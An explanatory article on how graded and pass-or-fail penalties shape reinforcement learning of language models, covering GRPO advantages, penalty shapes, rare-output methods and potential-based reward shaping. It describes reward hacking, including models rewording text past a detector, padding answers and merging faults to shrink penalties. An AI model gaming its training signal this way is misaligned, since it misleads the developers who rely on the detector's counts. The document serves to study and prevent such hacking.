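# Graded penalties for unwanted outputs in reinforcement learning

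## What a graded penalty is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on language models that have already learned to write from large amounts of text, scoring the models' answers to prompts. Many developers also subtract points for things they want less of, such as stock phrases, false claims or needless length. A *pass-or-fail penalty* subtracts the same number of points from any output that contains at least one unwanted item. A *graded penalty* subtracts more points when the output contains more unwanted material.

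Reinforcement learning can lead a model to overuse a word. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories, using scores from a second model that predicts which stories human readers prefer. After 200 training steps, almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. In a parallel run on counselling conversations, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Public chatbots have also overused "delve" and "intricate", though less severely. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) cites an investigation of those two words by Juzek and Ward, who found evidence consistent with training on human preferences contributing to the overuse but left the cause open.

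Suppose the designer decides to penalize the word "galactic", and one story uses it once while another uses it ten times. If the penalty is half a point per story, each story loses 0.5. If it is half a point per use, the first story loses 0.5 and the second loses 5. The two rules have the same target word, detection method and penalty for a single use, so they differ only in whether repeated uses add to the penalty. The effect of that difference on the model depends on how training turns a score into a change in the model.

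### From a score to a changed model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives these probabilities from the prompt and the text so far. It depends on the model's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers written together as θ. A *rollout* is one attempt at a prompt, from the first token to the last.

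Each rollout receives a *reward*, a single number. It may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or from a judge model that applies written criteria. In the "galactic" run it came from a preference reward model. The number carries no information about which words to change. Training gets around this with a formula called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ A · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here J is the average reward, x is the prompt and y is a rollout. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to raise a quantity fastest, and E stands for an average over many rollouts. So ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the change to the parameters that would make rollout y more probable. The formula multiplies that change by A, the *advantage*, and averages the results. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of A scales the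 change.

The advantage is the reward minus a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. Suppose all rewards fall between 7 and 9. Without a baseline, training would raise the probability of every sampled rollout, the poor ones only slightly less than the good ones, and it would take many samples for the difference to show. With a baseline of 8, training immediately lowers the probability of the poor rollouts. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must sum to one, so pushing them all up equally has no effect.

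Older methods train an additional network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces that network with a comparison. The model writes a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and each one's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. With a group of four, of which three are right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four had been wrong, every numerator would be zero and the group would teach the model nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*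 (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards inside a group drives the update, however many of the rollouts are bad.

Recent systems often change this method. Baldo and colleagues subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter language model, also without this division. The training method compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group and discards groups whose rewards are all equal.

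Many training set-ups also include a *KL penalty* for drifting away from the model's behaviour before this training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each token, a common estimate takes the logarithm of its current probability and subtracts the logarithm of its probability in a frozen copy of the earlier model. If the frozen copy opened a reply with "Okay" 1% of the time and the current model does so 60% of the time, that token contributes log(60), about 4.1, times a weight β. The penalty applies whether the drift is good or bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a model that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. However, Mellum2's developers set the penalty to zero and report that recent large open systems have converged on leaving it out, although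 Baldo and colleagues still keep a KL term.

### The parts of a penalised reward

With a penalty for unwanted outputs, the reward becomes

r = r_task − penalty(N)

The *task reward* r_task measures how well the model did the job. N is the number of unwanted outputs found by a *detector*, which can be a word search, a trained classifier or a judge model. The penalty function converts N into an amount to subtract from the task reward. Most penalty functions contain a *penalty weight*, λ, which sets how much an unwanted output counts relative to the task reward. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a penalty of 0.5 per "galactic" gives a correct answer with three uses a score of −0.5, below a wrong answer with none. Because the baseline removes whatever the rollouts in a group have in common, the effect of λ depends on its size relative to the differences in task reward between them,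 and the absolute level of the scores has no effect.

The designer also chooses what counts as one unwanted output. Baldo and colleagues keep a list of bad habits, such as stacking several questions in one reply, and a judge model returns yes or no for each. The reward is the preference score minus 0.5 for every yes. The penalty is therefore graded by how many different habits a reply shows, but each habit counts only once. A reply that shows three different habits loses 1.5, while one that shows a single habit ten times loses 0.5.

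The table lists the main penalty shapes. The last three columns show the penalty for one, three and ten unwanted outputs, with λ = 0.5, a cap at M = 4, k = 0.5 and an answer of L = 500 words. The term 1[N ≥ 1] equals 1 if the detector finds any unwanted outputs and 0 otherwise. In the multiplicative row, m(N) is a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as N grows. The figures in that row use a task reward of 2 and m(N) = exp(−0.1N).

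| Shape | Fine | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | λ · 1[N ≥ 1] | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Count | λN | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Capped | λ · min(N, M) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Saturating | λ · (1 − exp(−kN)) | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Rate | λN / L | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Multiplicative | r_task · (1 − m(N)) | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.26 |

The *marginal penalty* is the added penalty for one more unwanted output, given those already present. It is always λ under the count penalty, but under the pass-or-fail penalty it is λ for the first unwanted output and zero for every later one. The figures in the rate row are tiny only because a share is smaller than a count and so needs a larger weight. With λ = 50, the same answers would lose 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0.

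All of these shapes, or close variants, appear in published work, usually to penalize repetition. *NPG-Muse* (2025) uses the pass-or-fail form, in which a response loses exactly 1 if any string of at least 20 characters occurs five times in a row. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a count, penalizing a sentence in the model's reasoning by a fixed weight for each earlier sentence that it resembles too closely. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026) uses a rate, penalizing the share of three-token sequences in a response that are duplicates. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), a paper on agents that reason about images, uses a penalty that rises in steps to a cap. The penalty is 1.5 for a word that occurs at least 10 times and 3.0 for one that occurs at least 20 times, with no further increase beyond that.

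A multiplicative penalty removes a fraction of the task reward. Mellum2's developers reduce the reward for a correct answer in three tiers as certain words accumulate, and *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on how many emotion words the model lists. This kind of penalty has no effect on a rollout whose task reward is zero. The task reward also cannot be negative, because shrinking a negative score would raise it.

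The published penalty closest to the saturating shape is also multiplicative. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) describes a reward for rewriting sentences in simpler Catalan. If an output is more than five words longer than the reference, its reward is multiplied by exp(−4 · excess / reference length). With a 20-word reference, an output of 25 words keeps its full reward, while one of 26 words keeps 30%, one of 27 words 25%, and one of 40 words about 2%. The five-word allowance makes the penalty start abruptly. The sixth extra word removes 70% of the full reward, and the seventh removes about 5%.

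### Where the fine lands

A formula for the size of a penalty doesn't specify which tokens receive it. Most set-ups give the whole reward at the end of the rollout. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* assigns the sum of all rewards and penalties to the last valid token. Standard GRPO then gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, which *FIPO* (2026) describes as uniform credit regardless of what each token contributed. If a story loses half a point for one "galactic", the penalty lowers the advantage of its opening sentence and its best line of dialogue as much as that of the word itself. The word stands out only over many rollouts, because it keeps appearing in penalized ones, while the other tokens appear in both penalized and unpenalized ones.

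The alternative is to penalise the part of the output where the fault occurs. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step separately and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on. A low score for step three of five therefore lowers the advantage of tokens in steps one to three but not in the last two. When the answer is correct, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* applies each sentence's reward only to the tokens of that sentence. When the answer is wrong, every token of the reasoning gets −1.

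A *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, allows for settings between these arrangements by controlling how much a reward or penalty counts toward earlier tokens. A penalty counts in full at the token where it is applied, γ times as much one token earlier, γ² times as much two tokens earlier, and so on. At γ = 1, it counts in full all the way back to the start of the rollout, while at γ = 0.9 it counts only about 35% as much ten tokens back. The experiments in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggest that different parts of a reward need different values of γ. A repetition penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves with a low γ, while the reward for a correct answer needed a high one. The paper's presumed explanation is that precise feedback about where the repetition occurred makes it easier to unlearn.

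### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer intended. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer cares about, from the proxy, which is the formula that training maximises. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected true reward. In their example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

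This is a demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, any pair of rewards can be hacked unless one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs when a proxy tracks the true reward under the model's initial behaviour, but optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start.

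A penalised reward is still a proxy, because N covers only what the detector finds, and the designer may object to more than that. If the word "galactic" is penalised, a model could bring N to zero by writing "interstellar" instead. Whether that counts as hacking depends on the designer's complaint. If the designer was only tired of one adjective, the penalty has worked. But Baldo and colleagues describe their story-writing model as having collapsed onto a single theme regardless of the prompt, and a word search would record the change of adjective as a complete success even if the stories kept the same theme.

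## How the shape of a penalty changes the learning signal

A penalty can change a model only through differences in reward between rollouts. Whether it creates such differences depends on its shape and on how often the model already writes unwanted outputs. Suppose a model answers every prompt in exactly ten sentences, and each sentence independently has probability p of being unwanted. Training uses groups of eight rollouts. For now, all eight do the task equally well, so only the penalty can make their rewards differ.

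### Groups in which every answer loses the same amount

At p = 0.5, an answer is clean with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that a group of eight contains no clean answer is (1023/1024)⁸, about 99.2%. In such a group the pass-or-fail penalty subtracts λ from every reward, so the model learns nothing about unwanted sentences. A count penalty subtracts the same amount from all eight rewards in only about one group in 50,000, because the number of unwanted sentences varies between answers, with a mean of five and a standard deviation of 1.58.

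*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, gives the probability that all G rollouts in a group get the same reward under pass-or-fail scoring as q^G + (1 − q)^G, where q is the probability that a rollout passes. In the example, q is (1 − p)¹⁰, the chance of a clean answer. The table applies the formula to five values of p, and its last column shows how steeply the expected pass-or-fail penalty rises with p.

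| p | Clean answers | Groups with no variation, pass-or-fail | Groups with no variation, count | Slope of expected pass-or-fail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.002% | 0.02λ |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | 40.3% | 0.01% | 1.34λ |
| 0.1 | 34.9% | 3.3% | 0.07% | 3.87λ |
| 0.05 | 59.9% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 6.30λ |
| 0.02 | 81.7% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 8.34λ |

Suppose each of an answer's ten sentences is independently unwanted with probability p. The answer then contains 10p unwanted sentences on average, so the expected count penalty is 10λp and its slope is 10λ at every p. The expected pass-or-fail penalty is λ(1 − (1 − p)¹⁰), and its slope is 10λ(1 − p)⁹. The factor (1 − p)⁹ is the probability that the other nine sentences are clean, which is the only case where cleaning up the tenth changes the result. At p = 0.5 this factor is 1/512, so a small reduction in p lowers the expected pass-or-fail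 penalty only 1/512 as much as it lowers the expected count penalty with the same λ.

At p = 0.02, the two penalties subtract different amounts from only 2% of answers, because about 82% of answers are clean and most of the others contain exactly one unwanted sentence.

The slopes are averages over very many rollouts. In an actual GRPO run at p = 0.5, the pass-or-fail signal would be rare but large. About one in 128 groups of eight contains a clean answer, and after division by the standard deviation that answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each of the other seven gets −0.38. The model can learn from this, but most of the computation is wasted. *EP-GRPO* (2026) measured this kind of waste in a run on mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with no variation in reward, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training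 to 61.8% late. Improvement can cause such a rise, because rewards are identical when all eight answers are right, just as they are when all eight are wrong.

With pass-or-fail scoring, GRPO's update is largest when half the rollouts pass, as *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows for a simplified version of the algorithm. In the ten-sentence example, half the rollouts pass at p ≈ 0.067, or about two unwanted sentences for every three answers. A pass-or-fail penalty is therefore most informative when the model already writes fairly few unwanted sentences.

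### Whether fewer faults means progress

The count penalty works well in this example because the unwanted sentences are independent of each other. An answer with three of them is closer to a clean one than an answer with six, and each sentence the model learns to avoid is a permanent gain. In other tasks, partial success doesn't always bring the model closer to full success or produce a permanent gain.

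Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared two rewards for programs written by a language model. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, while the graded reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, the graded reward led early on, but its advantage faded. At the end, 40.9% of single attempts at new problems succeeded with the graded reward and 40.6% with the pass-or-fail reward. At least one of 16 attempts succeeded on 55.6% of problems with the graded reward and 57.6% with the pass-or-fail reward. With a different model, which had 4 billion parameters, 44.2% of single attempts succeeded with the graded reward and 46.4% with the pass-or-fail reward.

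Among groups with any variation, 77.5% had three or more distinct scores, so sparse variation was not the problem. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no rollout in the group had passed every test, which is where graded scoring should help most. They applied one GRPO update computed from the partial scores and found that it hardly raised the probability of a known correct program. A judge model sorted the failed programs into those that needed a small repair and those whose whole approach was wrong. On 57.4% of the problems, at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one repairable program had a negative one. In one problem, each cell of a grid had to be filled with the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything into one enormous integer passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and it outscored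 a program with a better approach and a small bug.

The usefulness of counting unwanted outputs depends on what they are. Removing one of five stray words fixes a fifth of the problem, but removing one of five false statements that follow from the same mistaken premise may leave that mistake in place.

A designer can also change the scoring partway through training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) did this on programming tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt, first rewarding the share of tests passed and then switching to a pass-or-fail reward. The graded reward alone soon stopped helping. After the switch, and a long stretch of searching, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and the share of problems it could solve within a fixed number of attempts rose by almost 100 percentage points. Li and colleagues also tried this order, with 256 graded steps followed by 512 pass-or-fail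 steps, but their model scored 40.6% on single attempts, the same as without the graded steps. One likely reason is that most of their training problems could produce some variation in reward without partial credit, since the model solved 2,702 of the 3,521 at least once in the pass-or-fail run.

### What the next unwanted output costs

Once an answer contains an unwanted sentence, the penalty discourages another only if adding it increases the penalty. A pass-or-fail penalty is the same for one unwanted sentence as for several, so it doesn't discourage any after the first. A penalty capped at four unwanted sentences has the same problem after the fourth.

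A saturating penalty has no sudden jump, but the amount each further unwanted sentence adds shrinks toward zero. With λ = 1 and k = 0.2, the first unwanted sentence adds 0.181 to the penalty and the tenth adds 0.030. In a longer answer, the twentieth would add 0.004, which almost any small gain in task reward would outweigh.

In law and economics, the same idea is called *marginal deterrence*. Stigler (1970) used it in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* to explain why punishments should not all be severe. He argued that if a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000.

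Capping a penalty, so that unwanted sentences beyond a certain number add nothing to it, limits how far one terrible answer can pull the mean and standard deviation of its group. If seven answers contain between three and six unwanted sentences and the eighth contains 200, a penalty that counts every unwanted sentence leaves almost no difference among the seven after normalisation. A cap at ten would preserve those differences.

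### Rewarding the least bad answer

Suppose GRPO samples a group of four answers with 3, 5, 6 and 10 unwanted sentences. A count penalty of λ per unwanted sentence gives them rewards of −3λ, −5λ, −6λ and −10λ. The mean is −6λ and the standard deviation is 2.55λ, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. Training makes the answers with three and five unwanted sentences more likely, although a reader would reject both.

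If nothing else in the reward varies, the penalty weight λ doesn't affect these advantages, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. In systems that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as Mellum2's, the advantages are 3λ, λ, 0 and −4λ, so a larger λ means a larger update.

When the task reward also varies, λ determines which answers score above the baseline. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a group contains a correct answer with three unwanted sentences, a correct answer with none, a wrong answer with none and a wrong answer with one. At λ = 0.1 the rewards are 0.7, 1, 0 and −0.1. The mean is 0.4, so the first answer gets a positive advantage. At λ = 0.5 the rewards are −0.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. The mean is 0, so training pushes the first answer down as hard as the last. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that such reversals can occur when a designer adds other terms to a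 reward for correctness. A pass-or-fail penalty of 0.5 would give the first answer 0.5, above the group's mean of 0.25.

The influence of a fixed λ also changes during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, the term with the largest variance dominates. If half the answers are correct, the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The count's standard deviation falls from 1.58 at p = 0.5 to 0.44 at p = 0.02, so the penalty's share of the signal shrinks as the model improves. The guide recommends GDPO, a variant that normalises each reward separately before weighting and adding them. This keeps the terms in proportion but loses information about severity. If only one answer in a group of eight contains unwanted sentences, its normalised penalty is −2.65 whether it contains one or ten.

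*GOPO* (2026) discards even more information by using only the rank of each rollout in its group. The best rollout gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are spaced evenly between them. The four answers would get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2 under any penalty that rises with each extra unwanted sentence. A count and a saturating penalty therefore produce different advantages only when they rank the combined rewards differently.

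Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *CoRPO* that GRPO can give bad answers positive advantages. They trained a language model to judge two candidate solutions to a coding or mathematics problem by rating each −2, −1, 1 or 2. The reward was 1 or 0.5 if the correct solution received the higher rating, depending on the margin. It was −1 if the ratings tied or the wrong solution was rated slightly higher, and −2 if the wrong solution was rated much higher. In one of their examples, the model preferred the wrong solution by a small margin and received −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this failure an advantage of +0.125. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of rollouts were failures with positive advantages.

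Their correction replaces the baseline with

b = max(R_min, mean(r_1, …, r_G))

where R_min is the lowest reward that the designer regards as acceptable. A rollout below that threshold can never receive a positive advantage. In the example above, R_min was 0 and the advantage became −1. Once the group's mean rises above the threshold, the method works like ordinary GRPO without the division. If a designer applied it to the four answers and accepted only clean ones, their advantages would be −3λ, −5λ, −6λ and −10λ. Accepting up to four unwanted sentences would give +λ, −λ, −2λ and −6λ.

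The results are mixed and the differences small. On the kind of problem used in training, ordinary GRPO had higher average accuracy over 16 attempts, with 67.1% against 65.5% for coding and 63.0% against 61.5% for mathematics. On the other kind, the corrected version scored higher. Models trained on coding averaged 61.7% on mathematics with the correction and 60.2% without it, while those trained on mathematics averaged 47.2% and 47.0% on coding. Garg and colleagues emphasise the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. For models trained on coding, this share on mathematics was 90.1% with the correction and 88.8% without it, a difference of about two problems in a test set of 157.

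Theory also suggests that the effect should be modest. While the group mean stays below R_min, the new baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. On average, giving the answer with three unwanted sentences a positive advantage just moves probability away from worse answers. The correction does change individual updates, each of which is computed from a handful of rollouts. According to Garg and colleagues, ordinary GRPO concentrates probability on solutions the model already favours, and learning mainly from failures early in training prevents this. Their measurements do show that, under the correction, probability gains are more even between correct solutions that were likely at the start and those that were unlikely.

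In the same paper, finer grading gave worse results. When the model gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of the four values, average accuracy was 37% rather than 56% on the training domain and 50% rather than 53% on the other domain. The share of problems solved at least once hardly changed. Garg and colleagues suspect that small amounts of partial credit produced a weak signal.

Fine-grained scores are also noisier when a judge model supplies them. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, had a 30-billion-parameter model score eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts from 1 to 10, and repeated every scoring 16 times. The median agreement between the repeated rankings was 0.614 on a scale from 0 to 1, while they suggest that stable training needs about 0.9. In GRPO, a single wrong score changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If the judge had miscounted and the answer with 10 unwanted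 sentences really had 6, the correct advantages would have been +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

Their remedy, ODRPO, treats a graded score as a sum of pass-or-fail scores. For a ten-sentence answer, a count penalty is the sum of ten pass-or-fail penalties, one for each threshold from "at least one" to "at least ten". A count of six crosses the first six. ODRPO computes a separate normalised advantage at each threshold and adds them up. A threshold crossed by every answer or by none contributes nothing. The miscount from six to ten would affect only the thresholds from seven to ten. The method can also give more weight to thresholds that about half the group meets, which for a count penalty would shift weight toward thresholds near zero as the model improves. On three benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.481 with the better version of ODRPO, compared with 0.469 with GRPO.

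### Cheap ways to a smaller penalty

These calculations all assume that a lower N is an improvement, but a model can lower its penalty in other ways, and each penalty shape makes different ones easy. The next table starts from an answer with ten sentences, five of them unwanted. The count and pass-or-fail penalties use λ = 1, and the rate penalty uses λ = 10 so that it starts equal to the count penalty.

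| Change to the answer | Count | Pass-or-fail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Drop four sentences, two of them unwanted | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Add ten harmless sentences | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Merge the five unwanted sentences into one | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Correct one unwanted sentence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reword one so that the detector misses it | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Reword all five so that the detector misses them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

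A count penalty rewards shorter answers even if the remaining text is no better. This matters most when useful content and unwanted outputs occur together, as when a model makes factual claims and some are false. A pass-or-fail penalty gives little incentive to shorten when p, the chance that a given sentence contains an unwanted output, is high. At p = 0.5, cutting the answer from ten sentences to five reduces the chance of a penalty only from 99.9% to 96.9%. At p = 0.02, the same cut nearly halves the chance, from 18.3% to 9.6%, and the incentive to shorten is about the same under both penalties.

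A model can reduce a rate penalty by *padding* its output with harmless filler, which lowers the share of unwanted sentences without removing any. Splitting clean sentences into shorter ones has the same effect.

*Merging* reduces the penalty by combining several false claims into one counted unit. If the detector counts sentences, one long sentence with five false claims receives the same penalty as a sentence with one. Counting claims prevents this but requires a detector that can separate them reliably.

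*Rewording past the detector* works against every penalty shape, but it is easier to learn under a count penalty than under a pass-or-fail one. A pass-or-fail penalty stays the same until the last detected item is gone, whereas a count penalty falls with each reworded item, by the same amount as for a genuine correction. This step-by-step signal also makes the count penalty effective at high p. Whether the model learns to reword or to correct depends on which it already does more often and on how each affects the task reward.

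The last response is to *accept the penalty* because the unwanted output adds more task reward than the penalty removes. Suppose an answer can include up to ten unwanted sentences, each adding 0.2 to the task reward. Under a count penalty with λ = 0.3, including any of them lowers the total reward, while with λ = 0.1 including all ten maximizes it. Under a pass-or-fail penalty with λ = 1, fewer than five lower the total, five break even, and all ten give the highest total because they add 2 for a penalty of 1. Raising λ above 2 removes this incentive but imposes the same large penalty for a single accidental fault. Some designers set a limit on the expected count instead of choosing λ directly, an approach common for robots that must avoid hazards.

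### Outputs too rare to sample

At very low p, changing the shape of the penalty no longer helps. If each sentence is unwanted with probability 0.0001, about 99.2% of groups of eight answers contain no unwanted sentences. The pass-or-fail penalty gave no signal in the same share of groups at p = 0.5, but here neither penalty gives a signal because the count is zero in all eight answers. A service that produced a million such answers would still deliver about a thousand with an unwanted sentence.

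Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this problem. Ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to sample it. Otherwise, the output becomes rarer only through side effects, such as training on similar text. The better the model gets, the fewer direct corrections it receives. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the bad outputs that remain. The second model aims to sample each output y with a probability proportional to

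π_θ(y | x) · exp(−β r(y))

The first factor favours outputs that the main model is still fairly likely to write, and the second favours outputs with low rewards, more strongly as β grows. Training then combines the usual update from the main model's own rollouts with an extra update, weighted by α, that lowers the probability of the outputs the second model has found. The second model keeps training to keep up with changes in the main model.

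Zhao and colleagues measured the effect exactly in a toy experiment. They gave DistilGPT2, a small language model, the single prompt "This man is a" and allowed at most two tokens of output, so they could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, while the evaluation counted an output as bad if it contained any word from a short list, mostly swear words. Two standard methods reduced the probability of a bad output quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and finished much lower, with almost the same average reward. Without a KL penalty, however, the main model ended up producing poor text such as "member member", which the classifier rated as harmless.

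The larger tests used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, 20,000 prompts and outputs of at most 20 and 100 tokens. An output counted as bad if it scored below a low threshold on a reward model. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward, including a KL penalty, and the frequency of bad outputs. It needs about twice the computation per update, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the alternatives. Fewer updates were enough because training was close to its final state. In settings with a weaker KL penalty, where the models were still improving, RePULSe fell far behind methods that had twice as many updates.

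The second model's search can also use either graded or pass-or-fail scoring. The graded version uses the factor exp(−β r), while the pass-or-fail version looks for any output whose reward falls below a threshold. The threshold generally worked worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the graded version always points toward lower rewards, while the threshold gives no direction if none of the samples falls below it. In preliminary tests on the smaller model, the two shapes gave similar results when used only to change the main model's reward, without a second model.

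Rewarding the least bad answers also did harm in an early version of RePULSe. It applied an ordinary policy gradient to the outputs that the second model found, with their average reward as the baseline. Nearly all of these outputs were bad, so the milder ones scored above the baseline. The update raised their probability, and the main model soon learned to write them. The argument that a baseline doesn't change the average update fails here because it assumes that the samples come from the model being trained, and these came from a search for bad outputs. A higher baseline helped, and the final method lowers the probability of everything the search returns.

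## A bicycle that rode in circles and the theory of reward shaping

An added penalty changes a rollout's total reward, so it can change which behaviour gets the highest total. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards or penalties to make learning faster, preferably without that side effect. The idea comes from animal training, where trainers reward small steps towards the desired behaviour. Much of the theory responds to a 1998 experiment that went wrong.

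In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function had "actually rewarded" the circling.

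The bicycle moves towards the goal for about half of every lap. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it gets roughly 40 metres closer and then 40 metres farther away, and only the movement towards the goal affected the reward. OpenAI described a similar failure in 2016, in which a boat-racing program kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race.

### Why the loop paid

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. The direct route from the first position earns −3 + 100 = 97. Moving forward and back again lowers the total by 2, so there is no reason to do it.

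Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the row. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move still loses 1, so a round trip earns 1. The direct route earns 106, but a bicycle that shuttles back and forth forever exceeds that total after 107 round trips. A bonus of less than 2 would have been harmless here, because a round trip loses 2 without it. In a realistic task, however, the designer would have to check the bonus against every possible loop.

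Subtracting 3 for each backward move removes the gain from a round trip. A backward move then earns −4, and a round trip totals −2, as it did before the bonus. Every route to the goal has three more forward moves than backward ones, so the bonuses and penalties add 9 to each route's total and leave the ranking unchanged. The bicycle now gets feedback on its first move.

### The theorem and its proof

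Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. A *state* contains everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. When action a leads from state s to state s′, the learner receives an extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

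where γ is the discount factor of the task. In the row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form is safe in every task, apart from rescaling the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this result is weaker than readers sometimes assume. Other additions, such as the bonus below 2, can still be safe in a particular task if the designer knows enough about it.

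In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) writes out the proof for rollouts that end. Let a rollout pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let R_i be the original reward for the move out of s_i.

1. The original total is U = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(N−1) R_(N−1).
2. Shaping adds γ^i (γΦ(s_(i+1)) − Φ(s_i)) for each move i.
3. The positive parts of these additions sum to γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γ^N Φ(s_N). The negative parts sum to −Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) − … − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)).
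4. Each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, for the arrival, and once with a minus sign, for the departure. These terms cancel, which leaves

U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is fixed before the learner acts, so it cannot favour one policy over another. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero if the rollout never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Single moves within a loop can still earn a positive extra reward, as Bahrpeyma points out, but going round the loop cannot give a policy more extra reward in total than other policies get.

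In a rollout that does end, the last term depends on the final state. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the learner prefers the final state with a reward of 0.

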